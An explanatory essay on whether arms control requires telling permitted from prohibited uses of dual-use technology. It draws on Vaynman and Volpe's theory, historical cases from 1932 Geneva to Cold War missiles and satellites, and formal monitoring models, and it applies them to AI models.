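# Distinguishability and arms control: must parties be able to tell permitted from prohibited uses, and can AI models be covered?

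## The argument and the ideas it rests on

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use the term distinguishability for how easily an outside observer can tell the military uses of a technology from its civilian uses. They argue that this property shapes which technologies states can agree to control. In their examples, a battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship because it has large guns and heavy armour and must be built differently, while a military drone often looks just like a civilian one. Distinguishability has become a more important question with artificial intelligence (AI), since the same system may help a company write software and an army plan an attack.

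In arms control agreements, states limit their weapons or what they do with them. Rivals may want such limits because arms races are expensive and can make war more likely. But nearly all technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. According to Vaynman and Volpe, every modern arms control agreement limits a military asset that has some civilian value. States therefore usually want to give up the military use and keep the civilian one. For example, a net for clearing debris from orbit closely resembles a weapon for taking down satellites, and a government willing to ban the weapon may still want the debris cleared.

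Monitoring means collecting information about what another party is doing. A state can do this from outside, with its own satellites, sensors and intelligence services (diplomats call these "national technical means"), or send inspectors if the other party lets them in. Verification means judging from that information whether the other party is keeping the agreement. Good monitoring does not guarantee verification. For example, a sharp satellite photograph of a rocket on its pad is very little help in judging compliance if the same rocket could lift either a scientific satellite or a warhead.

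### The argument in four steps

The idea that states must be able to tell uses apart before they can control a technology often appears as a single intuition. Spelled out, it has at least four parts:

1. States restrain themselves only if they can learn, in time to respond, whether the others are restraining themselves too.
2. To learn this, they must tell banned activity from permitted activity.
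3. With some technologies, banned and permitted activity look alike from the outside.
4. So over those technologies states make no agreements, or make agreements that fail.

The first step of the argument is plausible but does not always hold. How much warning a state needs depends on what a cheat could gain before anyone noticed. Late discovery does little harm if a violation takes years to matter, but even excellent monitoring may give too little warning if a rival can turn civilian stocks into weapons within weeks. States also sometimes sign treaties without much assurance that others will comply, as they did with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol.

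The second step assumes that the parties want to keep the permitted use. If they banned every drone, an inspector would not need to tell permitted drones from prohibited ones, because any drone would be a violation. States rarely want a total ban, because they would lose the civilian benefits. But how much they would lose varies a good deal from one technology to another, and so does the need for a visible difference between permitted and prohibited uses.

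The third step depends on the words "from the outside". An expert who could stand in the factory, read the design documents and follow the finished product to its buyer could tell permitted from prohibited uses of almost any machine. The conclusion therefore needs a further premise, that the parties cannot get close enough to see the difference or will not let each other do so. Vaynman and Volpe support this premise with a second property, integration, which is the extent of a technology's use across a state's armed forces and economy. The wider that use, the more an inspector may learn about matters outside the agreement. Without some such premise, the argument shows only that agreements over hard-to-distinguish technologies need more monitoring.

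### Three claims that are easy to run together

"No control without a visible difference" can mean several things, and the evidence bears on them differently.

- (a) No rule can be written. The negotiators cannot say what they are banning.
- (b) A rule can be written but not verified. Everyone knows what the words forbid, and nobody can find out whether the others obey.
- (c) A rule can be verified, but only at a higher price, in intelligence work, in intrusive inspections or in secrets given away.

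For most dual-use technologies, the least convincing claim is that nobody can write a clear rule. The rule "No party's armed forces shall operate armed drones" is clear, but checking whether parties comply with it is difficult.

The claim that nobody can verify such a rule is more serious, but as a general statement it has a well-known counterexample in nuclear technology. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, yet states have accepted international inspectors in their civilian plants. This case supports the claim that verifying such a rule demands more of states, since the inspectors are there because looking from outside was not enough.

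Vaynman and Volpe argue that low distinguishability makes arms control harder because it raises the amount of information a state needs. Gathering more information costs money or requires access that the other side dislikes granting, so the range of acceptable agreements shrinks. They explicitly decline to treat the outcome as a yes or no. They also reason "all else being equal", leaving aside the balance of power, domestic politics and worries about enforcement, any of which could matter more in a given case. At the extreme, where a technology is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, there may be few or no agreements whose benefits outweigh their security risks. They call this region the "dead zone".

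They aimed partly to correct an older habit of treating "dual-use" as a yes-or-no property. On that approach, armoured vehicles and nuclear technology look equally hard to control because both have civilian uses, even though a tank is easy to tell apart from a security van.

Vaynman and Volpe do not always keep to the milder claim. They write that detection and disclosure problems "doom" agreements in the dead zone, and that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". A reader who saw only those phrases would conclude that verification is impossible. The difference matters in practice because better sensors could make verification less intrusive, and a frightening enough arms race could make states willing to accept more intrusion. Vaynman and Volpe hold monitoring capabilities constant in their theory to isolate the effect of the technology, but they acknowledge that those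 capabilities change in practice. So even if they are right about how the constraint works, its severity for any particular technology has to be reassessed as monitoring improves.

### The attempt of 1932

Diplomats tried to base disarmament on differences between kinds of weapon long before anyone wrote about dual-use technology in these terms. The World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932, approved the principle of "qualitative disarmament" that April. This meant selecting certain classes of weapon for prohibition or international control instead of only cutting numbers. The conference then asked technical commissions to identify the weapons that were most specifically offensive, most effective against national defence or most threatening to civilians. According to *Reducing Offensive Capabilities* (Ter Borg, 1992), one hope was to rule out a "lightning attack"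 by prohibiting the hardware for one. The British government told Parliament in June that the task had involved "much arduous work and lengthy discussion" (Hansard, 1932).

The work on land weapons stalled over tanks. In a telegram that reached Washington on 31 May, Gibson, the acting chairman of the American delegation, reported that the technical committee had found no workable distinction between tanks and armoured cars and had grouped them together. Britain proposed to count all armed and armoured vehicles above 25 tons as offensive. France answered that only tanks of about 70 tons could be used against permanent fortifications, so only those should count as offensive. Gibson noted that this seemed to contradict the French position as the Americans had understood it, that medium tanks might be offensive while very heavy ones, with their short range, could only be defensive.

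There was little more agreement on other weapons. *Disarmament*, a comment in a New Zealand newspaper that July, recalled that the land commission had at one stage reported that it could not agree on the offensive qualities of any land weapon. According to *Disarmament Overtures*, from British Official Wireless, the naval experts' report only recorded the powers' differences over capital ships, aircraft carriers and submarines. Time printed an exchange in which a French delegate called the German "pocket battleship" definitely offensive, and his German counterpart asked about the big ships that had blockaded Germany's ports in the World War.

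Colonel Strong, the American officer on the technical committee, blamed the failure on politics. By his account, as Gibson relayed it, the powers defeated in the World War wanted to abolish every weapon that the peace treaties denied them, France wanted no restriction on mechanised warfare, and Britain wanted to protect its lighter vehicles. Experts with such instructions would probably have failed to agree even if someone had proposed a good definition, so their failure doesn't prove that nobody could write one.

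Davies (2004), in *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34*, describes a British draft of March 1933 that capped tanks at sixteen tons and mobile guns at a calibre of four inches. Such limits replace the word "offensive" with something measurable. The conference failed anyway. France wanted security guarantees before it disarmed, Germany wanted equal rights, and the German delegation left for good in October 1933. On Davies's account, these disputes would have been enough to end the talks even with a clear distinction between offence and defence, so the conference is weak evidence that the lack of a distinction defeats an agreement by itself.

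In the League of Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological Weapons* (1932), a special committee of fourteen states observed that chemical substances become weapons only through their use, since people also make and employ them for entirely peaceful purposes. Despite this dual-use problem, the committee drafted a definition of the banned activity based on purpose. The definition covered the use of noxious substances to injure an adversary, as well as appliances specially constructed for that use. The committee deliberately left aside how to put the ban into effect.

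The Soviet delegation objected that prohibiting chemical weapons in wartime was of secondary importance, and that the conference ought to prohibit peacetime preparations for chemical warfare. The victims of a gas attack know it has happened, but when a country prepares for one, much of what an observer would see is a chemical industry. A ban on preparations, unlike the committee's ban on wartime use, would therefore have needed a visible difference between harmless and harmful chemicals, or else a great deal of inspection.

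### From offence and defence to civilian and military

In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) developed the old debate into a theory. He starts from the observation that the steps one state takes to protect itself tend to make other states less secure. This security dilemma can push two countries into an arms race that neither wanted. Jervis argues that the dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones.

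The idea of distinguishability comes from the second condition. If a country can acquire defences that are plainly useless for invasion, it can arm without frightening its neighbours. Peaceful states can then recognise one another, and they get some warning when a neighbour starts to acquire the means of attack. A ban on offensive weapons also becomes an obvious treaty for them to sign.

Jervis knew the Geneva debates and took seriously the difficulty of telling offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga had remarked that whether a weapon is offensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at". Anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them, because they covered its advancing troops. Jervis answers that many weapons are still clearly one or the other, even if some are not. Fixed fortifications,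 for instance, cannot occupy a neighbour's territory, although they can shelter an army that is about to do so.

This applies only partly to dual-use technology. The delegates at Geneva could all see the tanks but disagreed about what to call them, so a better definition might have helped. With drones, the words "military" and "civilian" are clear enough for most purposes, but the other side lacks the observations it needs to tell which one applies. A better definition does little to solve that problem, and the remedy, if there is one, is better information.

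Volpe examined that second situation in a 2019 article on 3D printing in nuclear programmes, which Vaynman and Volpe cite as the origin of their concept. Volpe asked whether other states can tell a country that wants nuclear energy from one that wants the bomb, given that both use much the same equipment, and argued that new production technology could make this easier or harder. A factory full of 3D printers reveals less about what it makes than one with special moulds and tools, so 3D printing would help a country hide a weapons programme. But because the process is digital, it might also make patterns of peaceful work more transparent, so honest countries could show their motives more easily than before. On this view, distinguishability can change as technology develops, which gives governments some reason to steer development towards machines that reveal what their owners are doing.

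The 2023 article widens the question from nuclear programmes to weapons technologies in general. Jervis, and Volpe in 2019, treated the visible difference mainly as a clue to motives. Vaynman and Volpe instead ask whether a given activity breaks a given agreement, a narrower question that is more useful to a negotiator. They divide distinguishability into four observable attributes, including physical appearance and the speed of conversion from civilian to military use. They then use it together with integration to predict which agreements states will find hardest to reach. AI falls among these hardest cases, which they call the "dead zone".

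They define AI broadly, as computing capabilities that use algorithms to learn from data and make decisions without human intervention. Much of the current debate is about AI models specifically. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called weights. Developers produce the weights by training, a long computation that repeatedly adjusts them using large amounts of data. Running the model means applying the finished weights to a new input, which takes far less computing for each answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable hardware and, with some further training, change what it does.

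## How a banned activity is told from an allowed one

Vaynman and Volpe name four things a monitor can examine to tell civilian from military activity: the physical characteristics of a technology, its development pathway, the pattern of its deployment, and the speed at which a civilian version could become a military one.

### Four places to look for a difference

Physical characteristics include size, shape, materials and any signals a machine gives off. Biotechnology scores low on distinguishability partly because some lethal agents that also have peaceful uses are microscopic. Air defence scores high because an air-defence battery has missiles beside it and an airport does not, although both use radar.

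The development pathway is the route from design to finished product, including equipment and production methods. Where the civilian and military versions share a route, a state can get most of the way to a weapon while doing ordinary civilian work. This was true of early space rockets, since the same booster served as both missile and satellite launcher. Early spy satellites differed more from scientific ones. According to the online appendix by Vaynman and Volpe, the first Soviet spy satellite, Zenit, used the same capsule that carried animals and later humans into orbit, but its cameras needed far better stabilisation, and engineers had to redesign much of the craft. Such a redesign helps a rival tell the military version from the civilian one only if the rival can detect some sign of it.

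Deployment covers where a state puts the technology and what it does with it there. The Soviet Union called many of its spacecraft "Cosmos" to obscure their purpose, but *U.S. Intelligence and the Soviet Space Program* (Richelson, 2015) describes how American analysts worked out a good deal from their orbits and launch sites. Spy satellites tended to fly over the poles, because the Earth turns beneath such an orbit and brings new territory into view on each pass. Some peaceful satellites also used polar orbits, so the orbit was good but not conclusive evidence. Missiles and space rockets of the 1950s stood on similar pads above ground, so their location did very little to distinguish them.

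Conversion speed is a slightly different attribute because it concerns what a machine could become rather than how it looks now. An early weather satellite on a fixed orbit could not readily become a spy satellite, let alone a weapon. A state that wanted either had to build it, which gave rivals time to notice. Later spacecraft that could manoeuvre and dock were more worrying because a government might quickly turn them into anti-satellite weapons. The possibility of fast conversion can make a genuinely civilian programme alarming even when the monitor has classified it correctly.

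Any of these differences is most useful when faking it requires a large sacrifice. Navies could once disguise a metal warship as a merchant ship, but the changes made it a worse warship. Hiding can also backfire. Civilian radars stand in the open, so camouflage around a radar suggests that it is military.

Vaynman and Volpe have no formula for combining the four attributes into a score. In their codebook, they ask the researcher to judge which attribute matters most for the technology and to note any that point the other way. This is sensible, since a monitor may need only one obvious difference, but it means their coding of rockets depends on judgement. They change the score for rockets from low to high around 1970, mainly because of how the superpowers deployed and launched them, although the underlying engineering stayed much the same.

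### Missiles and space launchers

The Soviet Union built the R-7 rocket as an intercontinental missile, first flew it successfully over its full range in August 1957, and used a modified version to put Sputnik into orbit that October. The Americans also used modified missiles, launching the early Mercury capsules on Atlas rockets. American analysts later wrote, in an assessment reposted as The Black Vault's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1973), that the early Soviet space programmes had relied entirely on boosters developed as ballistic missiles.

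In December 1962 the US intelligence community produced its first National Intelligence Estimate (a formal joint assessment) on the Soviet space programme. Its analysts reported that they had identified the programme's major facilities, but that the space and military programmes "have used the same boosters and launching facilities" (quoted in Vaynman and Volpe). They also cited a prominent Soviet scientist who claimed that the country made no distinction between military and civilian space projects. The Americans therefore knew where the rockets were but could not be sure what all of them were for.

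In January 1964 President Johnson proposed that the two sides explore a "verified freeze" on the number and characteristics of their strategic nuclear vehicles, which included long-range missiles and bombers. The space programmes were an obvious loophole. Under the American plan, as Vaynman and Volpe describe it, both countries would have

- declared the factories that made missiles and space boosters;
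- given notice of their plans for producing space boosters;
- announced every launch and let foreign observers see the vehicle beforehand;
- stated the intended use of each space booster.

Governments could have built as many space boosters as they liked. The declarations were meant to stop them from stockpiling "civilian" boosters and later converting them into missiles. The Soviet Union refused the inspections, and the talks ended without an agreement.

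Over the following years the two kinds of rocket became less alike. Space launchers became larger to lift heavier payloads. They kept using liquid fuel and flew from well-known sites with towers and support vehicles, often after days of preparation. Missiles had to survive an attack and launch at short notice, so they tended to use solid fuel and went into hardened underground silos, and eventually onto mobile launchers.

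The Soviets moved their missiles into hardened silos gradually. An American estimate published by the State Department put the Soviet force on 1 October 1963 at 105 to 120 operational launchers for intercontinental missiles, of which about 20 were hard silos. In December 1966, State Department officials wrote in the *Circular Airgram From the Department of State to Certain Posts*, a background message to American embassies, that the Soviets were "continuing to disperse their missiles in hardened silos". The officials thought Moscow was trying to make its missiles less vulnerable. If so, the Soviets created a difference that helped arms control, but for unrelated reasons.

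By the time of the 1971 estimate, American analysts could easily tell the two programmes apart. They explained that the Soviets had needed new boosters and launch facilities, separate from the missile force, for more "complicated" space missions. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, the United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed to limits that each could check with its own intelligence. Later treaties provided for inspections of particular military items, but none required access to civilian space factories or launches.

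Vaynman and Volpe conclude that the dual-use problem had blocked agreement in the 1960s and that the new visible difference removed that problem. The main rival explanation, which appears in several works they cite, including one that Vaynman co-wrote, is that reconnaissance satellites had improved. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the analysts of 1971 pointed to physical differences and separate development, not to better satellite cameras.

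That reply is only partly convincing, because analysts who can see more will also describe more differences. Richelson writes that the series of estimates reflected both the growth of the Soviet programme and the increasing American ability to monitor it. According to the National Security Archive, photographic satellites showed the number and type of launchers at a site, along with its buildings and ground equipment. These details distinguish a field of silos from a spaceport. Vaynman and Volpe themselves write in their appendix that the differences in deployment became more observable as intelligence improved. But no camera could have distinguished between identical boosters on a shared pad. SALT probably needed both a difference in deployment and the ability to observe it.

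Indistinguishability may also have been only partly to blame in 1964. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) already reported the first positive identification of Soviet long-range missile complexes. Two years later, analysts had identified 18 complexes with about 220 launchers, many of them unfinished. Much of the remaining ambiguity concerned boosters in factories and storage, which the freeze would have covered. The parties later changed what they were trying to limit. SALT I froze the number of fixed launchers, and a silo is much easier to count than a rocket in a warehouse.

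The politics had changed too. According to an official history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025), which its staff began in 1968, the Soviets complained that the freeze would permit a planned nuclear force shared by NATO members, and questioned the exclusion of tactical missiles. After the Americans presented their verification plan in August 1964, the Soviets called the inspections excessive. Their ambassador hinted privately that something might be possible without the inspections, but made no counterproposal. The agency's historian concluded that the Soviet Union would not accept measures that preserved American nuclear superiority. By the 1970s, the United States had largely lost that superiority. The rocket case is therefore good evidence that a visible difference can make inspections of civilian sites unnecessary, but weaker evidence that the freeze failed because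 there was no such difference.

The difference may not be permanent, either. China and Iran have both used mobile launchers for space rockets, and in 2022 Iran tested a solid-fuelled rocket both to put a satellite into orbit and to develop missiles. Observers have so far been able to tell civilian launches from military ones, and turning a space launcher into an intercontinental missile would still take considerable modification. But Vaynman and Volpe think rockets could become harder to distinguish again.

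### What false alarms do to a monitor

Telling banned activity from permitted activity is a classification problem, and the rarity of cheating makes it harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty covers 1,000 sites and 5 of them are cheating. A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating sites and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones would flag about 50 honest sites and 4 or 5 cheating ones. Most of its alarms would be false because there are so many more honest sites than cheating ones.

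| | 5% of honest sites flagged | 0.5% of honest sites flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating sites flagged (of 5) | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Honest sites flagged (of 995) | about 50 | about 5 |
| Total alarms | about 54 | about 9 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 8% | 47% |

In the left-hand column, a government that accused a rival based on one alarm would be wrong eleven times out of twelve. Once both sides know this, an alarm means little, and a cheat who gets caught can plausibly claim it was another false alarm. In the right-hand column, an alarm is right about half the time, which is enough to justify a serious investigation.

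The monitor cannot get from the first column to the second just by being stricter about what counts as suspicious. Suppose it gives each site a suspicion score, and the scores of honest and cheating sites form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The error rates in the first column imply that the centres of the curves are about 2.9 standard deviations apart (the standard deviation measures a curve's width). If the monitor raises its threshold until it flags only 0.5% of honest sites, it will catch about 64% of the cheats instead of 90%. To keep false alarms at 0.5% and still catch 90%, it needs the centres to be about 3.9 standard deviations apart, which means that honest and cheating sites must look about a third more different on this measure.

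A banned activity becomes easier to tell from an allowed one if the activities themselves grow more different, as missiles and space launchers did, or if the monitor measures them more precisely. Better measurement helps when the two look alike because of blurred photographs or missing data. It helps much less when honest sites vary and some actually resemble cheating ones.

The monitor can also send inspectors to all 54 suspicious sites. If they had the same error rates as the first test, about four violating sites and two or three compliant ones would remain under suspicion, and 62% of the accusations would be correct. However, inspectors would have to visit some 50 compliant sites, and each visit may expose unrelated secrets. The calculation also assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently, which is optimistic because a state that has prepared to deceive satellites has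 probably prepared to deceive inspectors as well.

### Inspectors in German factories

The Allied inspections in Germany after the First World War show how hard it can be to tell banned production from allowed production. The Treaty of Versailles limited arms manufacture, and Allied inspectors had to enforce the limit in a country with some 7,000 factories, many of which could make both military and commercial goods. The inspectors had orders to separate "machinery for general use" from machinery "especially intended for the manufacture of war material", such as lathes for making guns. According to the historian Richard Shuster, whom Vaynman and Volpe cite, this was difficult because many machines could serve either purpose. One firm, Rheinmetall, produced artillery under the guise of railway work.

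Destroying every ambiguous machine would have solved the classification problem. But the Germans argued that they needed their industry to pay reparations, and much of the machine-tool base survived. So inspectors had to keep returning, often unannounced, to check that factories had not secretly switched to military production.

These inspectors had about as much access as any monitor could hope for, but they still could not classify a general-purpose lathe by looking at it. They could see only the work it was doing that day, which the factory might change after they left. Inspections of this kind of technology have to be continual or unpredictable to be worth much. Germany accepted such inspections because it had lost the war, but a state negotiating as an equal might well refuse them.

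### How much certainty is enough

No monitor catches every violation, so governments have to decide what chance of missing one they can accept. In the talks on banning nuclear tests, this became a dispute over how many suspicious sites could be inspected. By August 1962 the United States and Britain were willing to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water without international control. Underground tests were harder to monitor because seismic instruments picked up some shocks that could be either explosions or earthquakes. The Western powers wanted the right to visit some of the sites where these shocks occurred.

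According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history, the United States proposed 20 inspections a year in 1958. New seismic data then suggested that there would be many more unidentified events than American experts had thought. In response, the United States proposed in 1960 limiting the underground ban to tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, the level at which it considered 20 inspections adequate. It dropped this threshold in 1962. In April 1963 the United States and Britain asked for seven inspections a year and seven automatic seismic stations, but the Soviets would accept no more than three of either. Premier Khrushchev described his offer of two or three inspections as a political concession. The treaty signed that August excluded underground testing and covered only the environments where the parties thought international control unnecessary.

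The invented example above bears on whether seven inspections or three was the right number. It shows that three inspections guided by good instruments can be more useful than seven guided by poor ones. If inspectors pick at random from the 54 alarms, three visits have about a 23% chance of reaching at least one real cheat, and seven visits have slightly less than an even chance. With the lower false-alarm rate, three visits have a chance of well over 80%.

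Even if the parties had known these odds exactly, they could still have disagreed. A 23% risk of exposure might deter a government that would lose a great deal from being caught, but not one that expected a decisive gain. Seismologists can estimate how often an earthquake will look like an explosion, but not how much a few secret tests would be worth to Moscow or how bad it would be for Washington to miss them.

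American officials disagreed about this. In late 1964 the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to review American test-ban requirements in light of expected advances in detection. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said they did not oppose a "truly effective" ban. But according to another volume of the agency's history, they wanted no sign that the United States had given up its reliance on inspection until the new methods were "in being and proven". Officials also split over the missile freeze, with the agency more willing than the CIA or the Defense Department to rely on American intelligence alone. Nancy Gallagher's history of the test-ban debates, *The Politics of Verification* (1999), argues that such disputes are political as well as technical. People who disagree about the value of arms control also tend to disagree about how much evidence is enough, so better instruments do not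 necessarily lead them to agree.

*Trust, but P(verify)*, a 2026 essay by Panda and James McKeon for people designing checks on AI, applies this history to current proposals. Panda and McKeon argue that the main obstacles to robust nuclear verification have been political, although technology limited it too. They warn that uncertainty about a rival's capabilities encourages costly worst-case planning, which good verification can help governments avoid. They admit that some worst-case thinking is hard to escape when the stakes are high, as American planners never really stopped fearing a Soviet first strike.

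Worst-case thinking can also shape the standard a government sets for verification. Nuclear safeguards use a more moderate standard. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civilian nuclear programmes remain civilian, aims for timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of material and does not promise to account for every gram. The standard depends on what a cheat could do with the missing material, and how soon.

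In the invented example, a stricter detection standard leads to more false alarms. Suppose a government insists on catching 99% of cheats instead of 90%, with the same instruments. Under the bell-curve assumption, the monitor must then flag about 27% of the honest sites, which produces nearly 280 alarms, fewer than 2% of them real. An agreement that was workable at 90% may look hopeless at 99%, even though the technology is just as distinguishable.

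A strict standard of detection is sometimes right. If one undetected violation could decide a war, a 10% chance of missing it may be too high, and a government that says so may be objecting in good faith. If violations unfold more slowly, a modest detection rate in any one year may be enough, because the monitor gets many chances. Opponents who call a treaty unverifiable and supporters who call its verification adequate should therefore both explain what a cheat would gain from a missed violation.

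## What inspection gives away

If a satellite photograph cannot show whether a factory is making banned weapons, the parties can agree to let inspectors look inside. Low distinguishability therefore prevents an agreement only if the parties are unwilling to accept that extra access. Governments' main concern, far more than inspectors' salaries, is that someone who comes to count one kind of weapon will learn about other weapons, the factory or the wider economy.

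Vaynman and Volpe gauge how much inspection would reveal by integration, or how widely a state uses the technology. Integration has two attributes, which they adapt from economists' work on general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine and the computer. One is the range and variety of uses. Aircraft have had many military and commercial roles for a century, while nuclear technology has only a few uses, though important ones. The other is marginal cost, the cost of making and using one more unit. A low marginal cost exposes secrets only indirectly, by helping a technology spread, as happened with small commercial drones.

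Military and civilian integration can differ, so Vaynman and Volpe score them separately. Armies use artillery for many purposes, but civilians use it for little besides avalanche control. Only specialised military units handle chemical weapons, while the chemical industry supplies much of the economy. The scheme has no clear rule for combining the two scores. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology and modern biotechnology identical scores (hard to distinguish, low military integration, high civilian integration), yet they place only biotechnology in the dead zone.

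Inspections can reveal secrets in several ways. Suppose two states agree to limit armed drones and open their bases and factories to each other. An inspector who examines an armed drone may notice a weakness that the unarmed military drones share, and will probably see other weapons nearby. At a civilian drone factory, the inspector can learn how many military drones the country could build in a war, and which buildings an enemy should bomb to stop production. The visit may also reveal the design of a power system that a foreign competitor would like to copy.

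Nuclear inspections reveal less because nuclear plants are usually separate from other activities. An inspector at an enrichment plant learns a lot about enrichment but very little about the country's tanks.

### The limits on monitoring

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) built a formal model of this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They start by noting that arms races are expensive, so two rivals could usually both gain by agreeing to the balance of power that a race would produce and saving the money. The standard explanation for why they don't is fear of secret cheating, but a state can dispel that fear by letting the other side inspect. Coe and Vaynman therefore ask why states refuse inspection.

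In the model, state A does the monitoring and state B may arm. In each period A offers B a share of whatever they are disputing. B then decides whether to admit monitors and whether to invest secretly in weapons. The investment costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it does not succeed in that period, A still detects the attempt with probability τ. B has no reason to cheat secretly as long as

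δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. W is what B can expect once it has the new weapons, V is what it gets if A catches and punishes it, and δ discounts the future. The left-hand side is what B risks losing. S is the surplus from the deal, which is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war. A can use this surplus to reward B for complying. B loses the reward if A discovers the cheating, either because the weapons appear or because monitoring detects the effort to acquire them.

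Solving for τ gives the lowest level of monitoring that deters cheating. This level is higher if B can arm quickly, or if the new weapons would greatly change the balance of power. For example, a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because cheating would change the balance less. If A can reach the required level with its own intelligence services, the two states can make a deal without inspections.

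Otherwise B must open up, and then there is also an upper limit. The more A sees, the better it would do in a war or an arms race. Beyond some point A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal, and B, expecting this, refuses the inspections. Formally, the upper limit is the highest τ at which the two sides' alternatives to the deal still add up to no more than the total value they have to divide. A's alternative is to exploit its knowledge, and B's is to shut out the inspectors and arm. When A's own intelligence falls short, a deal exists if and only if

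τ(min) ≤ τ(max)

If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, there would be no upper limit on how much monitoring the states could accept. Coe and Vaynman prove that the states could then always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. With good enough monitoring, neither side would be militarily worse off than without a deal, and both would save the cost of arming.

This result depends on two generous assumptions in the model. Monitoring can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm, and it becomes perfect with enough access. Allied inspections in Germany after the First World War are mixed evidence for the second. Inspectors struggled with general-purpose machines, but Coe and Vaynman cite British and French officials who thought the inspections worked.

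### Governments that feared inspection for other reasons

A government may refuse inspections even if it has no violation to hide. When the great powers discussed limits on land and air forces between the wars, the British Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how far Britain's stocks of war material had fallen. Some were at "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Britain had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to help protect France from a German attack, and ministers also feared that the French would learn from inspections how little the promise was worth.

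Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is a more dramatic and more debatable example. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The Special Security Office, whose job was to conceal those programmes, also guarded Saddam Hussein. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but inspecting them would have exposed his security arrangements to a government trying to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials mostly took Iraq's resistance as evidence that it still had weapons.

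Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. That seems too strong, because it assumes the United States would have settled for disarmament even though it was running a covert campaign to remove the regime. The case supports the more modest conclusion that a refusal to admit inspectors is ambiguous evidence of cheating.

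### An illustration with invented numbers

A much simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows how distinguishability and integration combine. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to each side. Each side needs a monitoring level *m*, between 0 and 1, to be confident that the other is complying. Each unit of monitoring exposes secrets, which harms the inspected state by *c*. The deal is worth making only if *m* × *c* is below 10.

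Low distinguishability raises *m* and high integration raises *c*. The four combinations correspond to the four zones in Vaynman and Volpe's scheme.

| Technology | m | c | m × c | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles since about 1970: easy to distinguish, few uses | 0.2 | 5 | 1 | Permissive zone |
| Warships: easy to distinguish, many uses | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | Disclosure constraint |
| Nuclear plants: hard to distinguish, few uses | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | Detection constraint |
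| Satellites since about 1970: hard to distinguish, many uses | 0.8 | 20 | 16 | Dead zone (no deal) |

Missiles need relatively little inspection, and inspecting them reveals relatively little sensitive information. Close inspection of warships would reveal much more, but states need little of it, so they can rely on their own intelligence or restrict where and when inspectors may go. Nuclear plants need a lot of inspection, but what it reveals is limited enough for states to accept. Only satellites both need a lot of inspection and would reveal a lot of sensitive information under it.

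Satellites fail this test because of the particular numbers. The deal would become worthwhile if its value rose from 10 to 17, perhaps because an arms race had become more frightening, or if *c* fell from 20 to 12. Negotiators have sometimes lowered *c*. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" and then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. Coe and Vaynman describe how it later proposed access to only one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the others.

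The calculation also treats the two sides as alike, which they rarely are. Coe and Vaynman point out that a country loses less from inspections when civilian firms own the relevant sites and a free press already reports on military affairs. It loses more when the army owns the factories and the government conceals the state of the economy. The loss from the same visit might therefore be 4 for one party and 12 for the other, and the second would refuse the inspection.

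The quantities *m* and *c* are also not independent. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, makes this point about monitoring the computing power that developers use to train AI models. Better analysis lets a monitor learn more about compliance from the same records, but also more about everything else. Records of chip availability and outages, for example, may reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival could also store the data and analyse it later with better AI. In the illustration, better analysis lowers *m* and raises *c*, so the product could rise or fall. Daley warns that better monitoring technology can therefore leave less room for agreement, unless engineers find ways to prove compliance without revealing the secrets around it.

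### Satellites before and after 1970

The most detailed evidence for the dead zone is the superpowers' failure to ban anti-satellite weapons. Satellites are a useful test because both their properties changed while the two rivals stayed the same. Vaynman and Volpe code satellites as moving from the permissive zone to the dead zone around 1970.

An American intelligence analyst concluded in 1969 that anyone who knew the signs could usually identify a Soviet spacecraft's type from public information about its orbit and radio signals. Satellites were also expensive and had few uses. The American CORONA spy satellite programme cost $850 million. Military satellites mostly did work related to nuclear forces, such as photographing missile sites, and played little part in ordinary military operations.

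The Outer Space Treaty, which the superpowers signed in 1967, bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit but has no provisions for verification. American officials considered inspecting launches but decided against it, partly because the Soviets might then have demanded to inspect the launches of American spy satellites. According to Vaynman and Volpe, officials believed that American intelligence could detect any deployment large enough to matter, although the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected.

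The treaty fits the theory, but it was an easy case. Neither side had much reason to cheat, since ordinary missiles could deliver nuclear warheads more cheaply and effectively than weapons in orbit. A ban on something nobody badly wants requires less monitoring, whatever the technology.

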